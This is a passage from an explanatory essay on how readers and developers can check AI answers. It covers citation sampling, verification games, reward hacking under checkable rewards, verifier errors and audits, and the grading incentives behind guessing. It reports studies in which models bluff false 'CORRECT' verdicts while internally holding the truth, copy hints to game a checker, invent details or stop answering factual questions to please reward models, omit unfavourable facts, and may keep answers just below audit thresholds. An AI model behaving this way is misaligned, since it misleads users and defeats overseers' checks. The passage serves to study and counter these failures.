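If the manager's time costs a dollar a minute, the first three checks are worth doing and the last is not. With only an hour to spare, the manager should do the first two, which take 45 minutes and cover $2,300 of expected harm. Spending the whole hour checking whether reminders caused the fall would cover $1,800. Even if the guesses were wrong by a factor of three, the trial's start date would not be worth checking.

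The audit rates given earlier are a starting point for guessing the chance of error. A model's stated confidence can help rank its claims if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. To estimate the harm an error would do, the manager can ask of each claim, "Would I decide differently if this were false?" If so, the conclusion depends on that claim, which Qian and Ge would call "load-bearing", and it belongs near the top of the list.

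They also suggest doing quick checks first. In their example, two test scores came from different test data. Opening the settings files would reveal this in about three seconds, while rerunning the experiment would take about 40 minutes of computing time and would not reveal it. A quick check can also make a slower one unnecessary. If the trial doesn't exist, there is no need to spend an hour checking its design.

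### Sampling the other citations

Suppose the answer is a long report, and 40 citations remain after the manager has checked the claims that matter most. Four of the 40 are bad, but the manager doesn't know that. If the manager checks five at random, the chance of missing all four bad ones is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

| Citations checked, out of 40 | Chance of missing all four bad ones |
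|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 21 | 4% |

Five clean checks are therefore weak evidence, since a list with one bad citation in ten would pass them more than half the time. A reader would need to check 21 citations, over half the list, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad one. For longer lists, checking a smaller share is enough. In a list of 400 citations with 40 bad ones, 28 checks would give the same chance.

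The manager should number the citations and use a random-number generator to choose which ones to check. People who choose by eye may favour well-known papers, which models are more likely to cite correctly.

A common rule sets the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by *n* after *n* checks that find no errors. If a share *p* of citations is bad, the chance of *n* clean checks is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which drops to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Thirty clean checks give a limit of 10%, and a hundred give 3%. The rule assumes that each citation checked has the same, independent chance of being bad and that the checker catches every error. It is rough for small samples (after five clean checks it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%), and it gives too high a limit when the sample is a large part of a short list.

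The manager's best guess is a different figure from the limit. If the manager considered every error rate equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next citation is bad after *n* clean checks would be 1/(*n* + 2), which is 14% after five checks and 4% after 21. A manager who knows that this model's sources often fail to support its claims should give more weight to high error rates from the start, which would make the final figure higher.

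Careless checking weakens all these results. A manager who checks 21 citations but notices only half of the bad ones that come up will miss all four 29% of the time instead of 4%. The limit also applies only to the kind of error the manager looked for, so confirming that 21 links work tells the manager almost nothing about how many of the pages support the claims.

If one of the five sampled citations is bad, the manager should check more citations or stop relying on the unchecked ones. Just correcting the bad citation and moving on would be a mistake, because one bad citation in five is compatible with error rates from about 1% to 66%.

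### Errors that share a cause

Bad citations often come in groups, for example because a search failed halfway through a job. This doesn't affect the table above if the manager picks citations at random from a single list. It matters if the manager checks several citations in a row or uses one report to judge the next.

Suppose a model's search tool fails in one report out of ten and makes half the citations in that report wrong, so 5% of the model's citations are wrong overall. A manager who checks 30 citations from a single report will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time. If the manager instead checks one citation from each of 30 reports, that chance falls to 21%. Thirty clean checks in one report are good evidence about that report, but they count as little more than one observation of how reliable the model is across reports.

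Sources can share errors. If ten reviews take their figures from the same flawed trial, an answer may match all ten, and checking it against them won't reveal the flaw. A second model used as a check may also repeat the first model's mistake if both search the same incomplete database.

Accurate citations are little evidence that the model's self-reports in the same answer are accurate, because the two kinds of claim go wrong for different reasons. If the decision depends on how much weight the model gave the randomised trials, the safest course is to find those trials and weigh them without relying on the model's account.

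### Checks that nobody can predict

Random checks have a further advantage when the speaker knows the reader's checking habits. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) analyses a listener who can check only one of a speaker's claims. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well in both previous jobs, but has time to interview only one former boss. The worker knows how both jobs went and will say whatever helps them get hired.

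Glazer and Rubinstein consider three workers, one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. The two weaker workers can each tell the same story as the strong one. If the employer believes that story after calling the first boss, the worker who did well only in the first job gets hired. If the employer calls the second boss instead, the worker who did well only in the second job gets hired. Rejecting everyone turns away the strong worker. They prove that under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision about the three workers add up to at least one. They call this the *L-principle*.

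Tossing a coin to choose which boss to call doesn't improve on that total, but randomness does help in another of their examples. Suppose an adviser's proposal deserves approval if at least two of three facts are true, and all eight combinations of true and false are equally likely. The best fixed rule is to approve it if the adviser can show that the first or the second fact is true. This rule gives the wrong result in two of the eight cases (25%), when only the first fact is true and when only the second is.

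The listener can instead ask the adviser to name two true facts, then check one of them, chosen by a coin toss. An adviser with two or three true facts always passes, but an adviser with only one has to name a false fact as well and fails half the time. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one true fact, so the error rate is half of three-eighths, or about 19%, and no other rule has a lower one.

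A fixed rule is sometimes as good or better. When a request deserves approval if the average of two scores is high enough, the best rule can be to demand one very good score. Suppose the two scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the required average is 0.5. Asking to see one score of at least two-thirds then gives the wrong decision in a sixth of cases, compared with a quarter for the coin toss.

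These results assume that the speaker knows the truth and adapts to the rule. Those assumptions fit a salesperson who sends the clinic an AI-written proposal and has noticed that the manager opens only the first link. They fit a chatbot less well, since it may lack information about which of its citations are wrong or how the manager checks them. Random selection is still useful with a chatbot, because the manager's habits then don't determine which errors go unnoticed.

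In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a similar game. One model, the sender, described a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, and gained by making some features look better than they were. Another, the receiver, had to work out the truth with only a few checks, and could check only half of the features. In a comparison using one pair of models, the sender invented and exaggerated much more when the receiver could check nothing. When the receiver could see the truth about everything the sender disclosed, the sender mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavourable facts instead.

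Omissions can therefore mislead even a manager who checks every statement in an answer, which is another reason to search for trials in which reminders failed. Making checks easier won't necessarily solve this. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) shows that, in theory, it can lead a sender to reveal less.

Readers can also check too much. In the game, the receiver that judged the features most accurately scored lower than another receiver because it spent more on checks. When Mahmud and colleagues told it how often the most successful receivers had checked, its spending on checks in the larger version of the game fell by 19% with no loss of accuracy.

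### Who pays for checking

A model can write a report with 40 citations in minutes, but a reader who spends five minutes checking each citation needs three hours and 20 minutes to check them all. If ten colleagues each check the same report, they spend over 33 hours in total. Their manager could save most of that time by checking the report once and attaching a note of what was checked and how, provided the colleagues trust the manager.

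Developers could take on some of the work. If an answer quoted the relevant passage and gave its location, and this cut each check from five minutes to one, the 40 citations would take 40 minutes. But checking takes up readers' time, not the developer's, so the developer has little reason to save it unless customers notice the difference. Qian and Ge compare this to a used-car market in which buyers can't inspect the cars. Answers that only look well sourced may likewise win out over better ones that take longer to check. They propose that tests of AI systems report how much effort checking takes alongside accuracy.

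People who pass on unchecked answers leave others to check them or deal with the consequences of any errors. Some lawyers have been fined for filing false citations, but a colleague who forwards an unchecked report usually faces no penalty.

If the manager has to check everything, using a model saves time only when checking is faster than doing the work. Suppose the manager would need ten hours to review the evidence without a model. Checking 40 citations at five minutes each would save more than six hours, but at 15 minutes each it would take the full ten hours. Properly checking a judgement, such as how much weight each trial deserves, may mean doing the whole job again, which would leave little reason to use a model. The model's draft may still suggest papers or arguments that the manager would have missed.

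Readers who check only some of a model's statements keep some of the time it saved them, but risk missing an error. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between cars by comparing cargo space with length. People using a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, finished faster than those using an ordinary search engine, and chose about as accurately when the tool was right. When it gave the wrong cargo space for one car, they relied on it too much.

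In a second experiment, highlighting doubtful figures in colour helped people catch such errors and left most other measures unchanged. Software that points readers to the most likely errors may therefore let them check less without missing as many. The highlighting has to be accurate, because it can also make readers distrust correct answers. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust even when it marked some passages as ones where the model's confidence was high.

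## What happens when training rewards checkable claims

A developer can check a model's claims during training, before any reader sees them. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running its code against tests. An answer that passes earns a reward, usually 1, and one that fails earns 0. The reward is called *verifiable* because a checker computes it, instead of it being based on the preferences of people or of another model. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the successful ones more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this training maximises the chance that the checker accepts an answer, which is the same as the chance that the answer is right only if the checker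 makes no mistakes.

### Paying for what an employer can measure

Economists studied a similar problem with employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina even gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

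In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two equally tiring tasks, so the worker spends each additional hour on whichever task pays more. If the employer can measure only one of them, any bonus for that task draws all the effort away from the other. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the available measure is perfectly accurate. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. The case for a bonus would be stronger if work on one task made the other easier, for example if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking.

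Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They assume that the AI divides limited resources among several qualities of an answer, only some of which the reward measures. Suppose citation accuracy and relevance matter equally, but the reward measures only accuracy. Suppose also that the AI's behaviour follows the reward and the developer's real aims in equal parts, so that relevance gets half its proper weight. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the AI spends 80% of its effort on accuracy and 20% on relevance. The answer's total value is then about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

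Wang and Huang conclude that incomplete evaluation always causes some distortion. But they compare the trained model with an ideal one, and a model can fall short of the ideal while being better in every respect than it was before training. The fixed budget is also a strong assumption, because a model that learns to search better may become both more accurate and more relevant. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much harm the distortion does.

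### Four distortions to expect

The theory suggests asking, for any reward, what the cheapest way to earn it would be. For rewards on checkable claims, this gives four predictions:

| What the reward pays for | A cheap way to earn it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A high share of supported claims | Add true claims that don't answer the question | Some rewards do pay for this, but it is unclear whether training increases it |
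| Few unsupported claims | Leave out names, dates and figures | Observed |
| Having citations | Add sources that contribute nothing | Mostly a prediction |
| A verdict that nobody tests | Give that verdict whether or not it is true | Observed in small models |

### True claims that miss the point

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, none of which fully matched its published results. The paper also compares the methods by using each to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and testing it on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. No method was significantly better overall than the model without this added training. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points and FactGRPO by about 18.

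There were two small exceptions, both on biographies. FAITH's answers had significantly higher precision (the share of claims that evidence supports) once irrelevant claims were removed, but only because the answers had shrunk to about one sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. On a measure that combines precision with the number of relevant facts, FactGRPO scored 0.342 and the untrained model 0.325.

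FactGRPO's reward can rise when a model adds irrelevant claims. Its main term is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that evidence supports. If a biography makes 12 claims and evidence supports 10, it scores 10/13, or 0.77. Adding ten true statements about the town where the person was born raises the score to 20/23, or 0.87, even though the two unsupported claims remain and the reader learns nothing more about the person. The reward also includes a relevance score from a language model, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed little.

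The reward formula gives models a clear incentive to pad answers with supported but irrelevant claims, but there is little sign so far that training on it made padding more common. In the reported results, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, and the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that gave long answers, including those with quite different rewards. About 11% of FactGRPO's supported claims in biographies were irrelevant, compared with 12% of the untrained model's. On general questions, the shares were 25% for FactGRPO and 20% for the untrained model.

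Longer training might change that. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO with about a tenth of the published amount of training, which could also explain why they did not match its published gains. The amount of padding is uncertain too, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic decisions to reject a claim as irrelevant.

### Safer answers with fewer specifics

A reward for precision alone gives a perfect score to an answer with a single safe claim. For example, the answer "Reminders are messages that clinics send to patients" would score higher than a useful summary of ten trials that contains one mistake.

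Errors in the checker probably make this worse. Amatya and colleagues scored long answers with a program called VERISCORE. On claims where two human annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would therefore penalise many claims that the evidence supports. If these tend to be obscure facts that are hard to find in a web search, a model would learn to leave out details that readers couldn't easily find themselves.

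In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that rewards based on a similar precision score consistently produced models that covered fewer facts. Their alternative also rewards coverage. For each question, they collected eight answers from the untrained model, made a checklist of the claims that Wikipedia supported, and rewarded later answers for including them. If the checklist had ten claims, an answer that included only one safe claim from it would receive a tenth of the coverage reward. They report that this method made long answers more factual in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Amatya and colleagues did not test this method, and their trouble with the other five methods is a reason to wait for an independent test.

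Training can also make a model give more specifics if the reward favours them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two *reward models*, which are language models trained to score answers. Neither could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained against it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. These were not verifiable rewards, but the results show that the same training method can lead models to avoid specifics or to invent them.

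### Citations for show

Rewarding a model for citations or working links creates an incentive to add sources that no claim needs, but there is little direct evidence that models do this. Wang and colleagues found that lists of external resources accounted for about 5% of the extra reward that models earned from the second reward model without a matching improvement in quality. Such lists resemble citations added for show, but the effect is small.

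*DR Tulu* (2025) trained a deep-research agent with a citation reward and several others. Halfway through, the researchers continued training in two runs, one with the citation reward and one without it. The final average score was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without. The agent's later progress evidently didn't come from the citation reward, although you can't tell from an average score whether its citations were useful.

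Requiring a model to pick a single source makes it harder to earn a reward by adding extra citations. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to find the paper that a researcher had cited at a given point in a published text. The model searches, reads and then selects one paper, and earns the reward only if it is the paper the researcher cited. Another paper might support the passage just as well, but selecting it would earn nothing.

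Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then offer a large bonus for the measured tasks without drawing effort away from the others. Similarly, a developer could train a small model hard on finding sources and leave another model to weigh the evidence.

### When a bluff pays

Suppose the clinic manager asks a model to review the script that calculates missed appointments. If the model replies that the script fails when a date is blank, the manager can test this by entering a blank date, but no single test could confirm a reply that the script is correct.

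Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when training rewards both checked and unchecked replies. Their models read short Python functions, half of which had a planted error. A model could answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, or it could just answer CORRECT. A checker ran each counterexample but did not test CORRECT answers. Answering CORRECT on a buggy function is therefore a *bluff*, a false verdict that earns reward because the checker cannot or does not test it.

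Three quantities matter:

- *r* is the reward for a counterexample that the checker accepts. A rejected one earns nothing.
- *b* is the reward for answering CORRECT, which the checker does not test.
- *p* is the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts.

On a buggy program, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. This gives the baseline rule that honesty survives training when

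pr/b > 1

One of the coding models, with three billion parameters, started with p = 0.735. If r and b are equal, pr/b is 0.735, so bluffing has the higher expected reward. If r is 1.5 times b, pr/b is about 1.10, so trying to find the bug does. The two expected rewards are equal at r/b = 1.36.

The training algorithm turns this small difference into consistent behaviour, because it has the model answer the same question eight times and reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average. Suppose four of the eight answers are bluffs, four are attempts, and b is 1. If r is also 1, the attempts earn 0.735 on average and the group averages about 0.87, so training makes the bluffs more likely. If r is 1.5, the attempts earn 1.10 on average and the group averages 1.05, so training makes the attempts more likely.

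Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They define collapse as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, but most that started well below 1 did.

A collapsed model could still tell the cases apart. Before this training, the researchers had trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of logic puzzle from the model's activations. In the collapsed models, the probe still scored the right kind higher in 92% to 99% of random pairs containing one puzzle of each kind. The models gave the false verdict even though their activations still held the information needed for the true one, which is a good reason to call it a bluff.

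### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The baseline rule leaves out the correct programs. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and training the model to give it there also makes CORRECT more likely on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition says that a training step makes the model more honest when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ (kappa) measures the pull from the correct programs. With the ordinary success rate p on the left side, 1 + κ starts at about 2.1 for the coding models. When r/b is 1.5, the coding model's pr/b is 1.10, which is above 1 but well below 2.1. The theory therefore predicts that honesty will fall at first, although it should survive under the baseline rule.

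This effect weakens during training. Once the model calls nearly every correct program correct, all eight answers in a group agree, so none scores above the average and the group no longer changes the model. The model can then become more honest again, as long as it still attempts some counterexamples.

Too high a reward for BUGGY causes the opposite problem, because the habit of answering BUGGY spreads to correct programs. The theory puts this ceiling at a pr/b of about 2.2 for the coding models. Before this training, the three-billion-parameter model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct. Its longer runs show both effects:

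| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Step 40 | Step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, honesty dropped to zero and was still recovering when training stopped. At 3.00, the model caught nearly every bug but called more than half of the correct programs buggy. The dip in honesty occurs at ratios up to about 2.1 and the ceiling is about 2.2, so almost no ratio avoids both problems on this task.

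The gain is also modest at the best ratio. On equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the model gave the right verdict 73% of the time before this training and 76.5% after 100 steps at a ratio of 2. The other three runs in the table ended below 73%. With only one run per ratio, a gain of 3.5 points could be luck.

### A real checker and a lottery

A reward below the threshold can still produce an honest model if the model improves quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this with logic puzzles, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the answer "it follows" even without a valid proof, so that it had the same role as CORRECT. When the conclusion did not follow, the honest answer included a complete list of what did, which a program could check.

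One experiment compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The lottery's chance of rewarding an attempt equalled the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same average value when training began. With pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less.

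The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted pr/b above 1. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts equally, so it gave no incentive to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between better attempts and the growing habit of bluffing. The model doesn't always improve fast enough. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers predicted that each run with the checker had only a 4% to 13% chance of recovering, and none of the three did. Those runs still ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

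The race suggests a schedule called "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with a high enough reward for checked answers to keep pr/b above 1, then measures the model's new success rate, and lowers the reward once that rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower reward. On the harder puzzles, a first phase that rewarded only valid certificates raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, which raised pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07 at r/b = 1.39. Three runs from the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout, while three trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering.

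These models have only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the tasks are artificial. Each bug in the Python functions came from a single change, and the researchers had tests that would have exposed it but deliberately left them out of the reward. They did not try the schedule on code. A common version of the training algorithm also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, which moves the threshold. A developer therefore can't simply adopt a ratio from these experiments, but could measure p before training and look for an early fall in honest verdicts.

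Readers can use the same reasoning without knowing how a model was trained. "I found no errors" deserves less trust than "it fails on a blank date", because a model can give the first answer without doing any work, and a developer may have rewarded that answer in training without testing whether it was true.

### Errors in the checker

The bluffing experiments used a reward that was known to give credit for an untested verdict. In ordinary training, a checker may accept wrong answers without anyone noticing. For example, a test suite may miss an unusual input, or a proof checker may confirm a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one.

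Moya and colleagues worked out when such errors grow. The share of correct answers is the share the checker accepts multiplied by the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of answers before training and 90% after, but the proportion of errors among accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by half, while the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 45%.

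Two effects change that proportion. First, errors that are already common among the accepted answers get more reinforcement, so they tend to become more common. Second, training favours whatever feature separates correct answers from rejected ones, so it will favour a shortcut that has more of that feature than a correct answer does. The second effect can also work against the errors, so they don't always become more common.

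They also prove that the training record alone can't show whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. The proof compares two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted answer is right and another in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same record, and no program that sees only that record can distinguish them. The result doesn't apply to a person who reads some accepted answers and knows the subject, because that person has information that the record lacks.

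An *audit* helps by finding out whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace a string of digits according to rules, while the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying it earned the full reward. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

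The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training. The correction makes the errors found in audits less likely without slowing the growth in accepted answers, so correct answers tend to replace those errors. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing every accepted answer raised it only slightly more, to 97.2%. The setting favoured audits because there was one obvious shortcut and an audit always revealed it. A rare error that takes a specialist hours to spot would be much harder to correct this way.

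### Many mild audits or a few severe ones

For a given budget, a developer can audit many answers and impose small fines, or audit a few and impose large ones. Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on a small model, using larger reward models to stand in for true quality. They fined an answer when an audit found that it had earned much more reward than its quality justified. They varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine but kept the product of the two constant.

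Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with very large fines barely changed that rate (67.2%), while auditing 20% with fines a tenth as large raised it to 71.4%. Part of the reason is that rare but very large fines let a handful of answers dominate a training step. More audits also provide more information about quality, which a developer has to pay for.

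Per audit, random audits improved the answers about as much as audits targeted at suspicious answers. The model may also have learned to keep its answers just below the level of suspicion that triggered a targeted audit, but the evidence is weak and the difference from random audits could be chance. If the effect is real, the model was in a similar position to a speaker who knows a reader's checking habits.

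### The case for checkable rewards

Rewarding answers that pass a check has worked in some fields. Moya and colleagues credit it with better reasoning in mathematics and coding, and cite DeepSeek's 2025 work on its R1 model. In these fields, passing the check is often close to what users want. A correct final number is most of what they need from a mathematics problem, and code that passes a thorough set of tests is usually useful. There is no comparable check for whether a biography is informative.

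Some of the evidence that models bluff also supports rewarding checkable claims. Bottman and Oblomkov's models bluffed when training rewarded a verdict without a certificate. On the logic puzzles, where both verdicts can have certificates, Bottman and Oblomkov also tried rewarding only valid certificates. The models in those runs stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. A developer can use the same approach wherever a checker can test every answer that training rewards. It doesn't help when one of the answers has no practical certificate, as with "this program is correct" for most software.

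Researchers have also trained models to give answers that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes an answer with supporting steps, and another (the verifier) accepts or rejects it. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the prover learns to write answers that the verifier can recognise as right. Anil and colleagues trained models this way in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the method made language models' outputs more legible.

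The verifier can keep learning as the prover changes, unlike a fixed set of tests, so a trick that fools it once may not keep working. But the verifier has to learn from examples that someone has already labeled correct or incorrect. If some of those labels are wrong and nobody has noticed, the prover can learn to write clear, persuasive answers that repeat the errors.

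## What happens when training rewards self-reports

A checker usually can't test claims like E ("I am 90% confident") and F ("I gave most weight to the randomised trials") individually, so rewards for checkable claims don't cover them. The developer can ignore self-reports during training, train the model to use a standard wording for them, or reward accurate ones in cases where somebody knows the truth.

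The choice affects how much a reader can learn from a self-report. Suppose a model is in some internal state in half of its conversations. With invented rates, Bayes' theorem gives:

| What training does | Reports the state when present | Reports it when absent | Belief in the state after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Fixes the wording | 100% | 100% | 50% |
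| Rewards accuracy | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Training that doesn't target self-reports can still change them as a side effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities for the options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, although nobody intended this.

On their own, models also give only weak signals of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging was somewhat informative, but its AUROC was only 0.56, barely better than guessing. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as which person they were about. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to these questions stated an assumption or noted that something was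 missing.

### Reports that follow a script

Developers have trained models both to deny having feelings and to express doubt about it. Anthropic wrote in June 2024 that it had previously trained models to say they were not sentient. By then, it was using character training to teach Claude that AI sentience is hard to determine and still very uncertain.

If training produces a denial whatever the model's state, the denial is what Milgrom calls a neutral signal, and it should not change what a reader believes about that state. The denial may still be true. It reflects what the developer wanted the model to say, and training the model to say it could be sensible if users would otherwise get attached to a chatbot on poor evidence.

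Scripted doubt has the same problem, though it sounds more honest. When Anthropic interviewed Claude Mythos 5 about its situation, 99% of the responses included the caveat that it could not distinguish accurate self-perception from an imitation of it. The caveat is probably correct, but because it appears in nearly every response, it can't help a reader pick out the responses that deserve more doubt. Anthropic traced similar phrases from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to training data about character, especially about uncertainty over consciousness. It considered the hedging appropriate but sometimes "overly performative".

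When a model departs from its trained answer, the new answer isn't necessarily accurate either. Berg and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about their subjective experience. Both models reported having some in every conversation that began with a prompt to attend to their own processing, but in at most 2% of control conversations. The prompt may have overcome a trained denial, or it may have led the models to imitate people who write about attending to their own awareness, since those people also describe experiences. We can't tell which from the change in wording without an independent measure of the reported state.

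### Rewarding honest confidence

Confidence is the easiest self-report to train because it can be scored against whether the answer is true, which a checker can often look up, without measuring anything inside the model.

The reward has to make honesty the best policy, and a *proper scoring rule* is one that does. The best known is the Brier score, the squared-gap measure that *ConfidenceBench* used, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right with probability *p* and states *q*, its expected loss is

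p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any misstatement adds to the loss. For a model that is right 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Expected squared gap (Brier) | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

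The last column shows that when the loss is the plain gap instead of its square, the model gets the lowest loss by claiming certainty. A developer who chose this harmless-looking measure would be training the model to be overconfident.

The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. If half of the same model's answers are right 95% of the time and the other half 45%, and it reports those probabilities as its confidence, its expected loss falls from 0.21 to about 0.15.

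Used alone, though, the score lets a model avoid any loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. An honest model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p², or 0.49 when p is 70%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely and stating its real chance of being right.

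Even with perfect training, a model's confidence reports may not be grounded. A model could learn that its answers about obscure trials are usually wrong and state 40% confidence in all of them, much as an outside observer might. The clinic manager could still use that number to decide which answers to check.

### Why models guess

"I don't know" is also a self-report, and most tests give it no credit. If a test awards one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

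*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the result. Three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the other two gave different invented meanings, and none answered "I don't know".

The old remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to deduct points for errors. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For a model that is 70% sure of its answer:

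| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. The right amount of caution depends on the stakes, and a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess when it is zero and abstain when it is high.

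They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, because some of the discarded answers had been right. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

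Guessing rates still vary widely between models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, looks at the questions a model fails to get right and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already a large improvement for OpenAI, whose rate fell from 92% to 51% between model generations (Artificial Analysis, September 2026). OpenAI's rate then rose again, to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

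The firm's overall score on this test penalises wrong guesses, and that changes the ranking. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48, but Opus 5.5 would rank above Carbon on accuracy alone if the score is right answers minus wrong ones, which fits the published figures. In that case, Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got 58% right and 5% wrong.

These developers all compete on accuracy-based leaderboards, so the grading can't fully explain why models guess. It penalizes caution, and some developers seem more willing than others to accept lower scores.

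### Training models to confess

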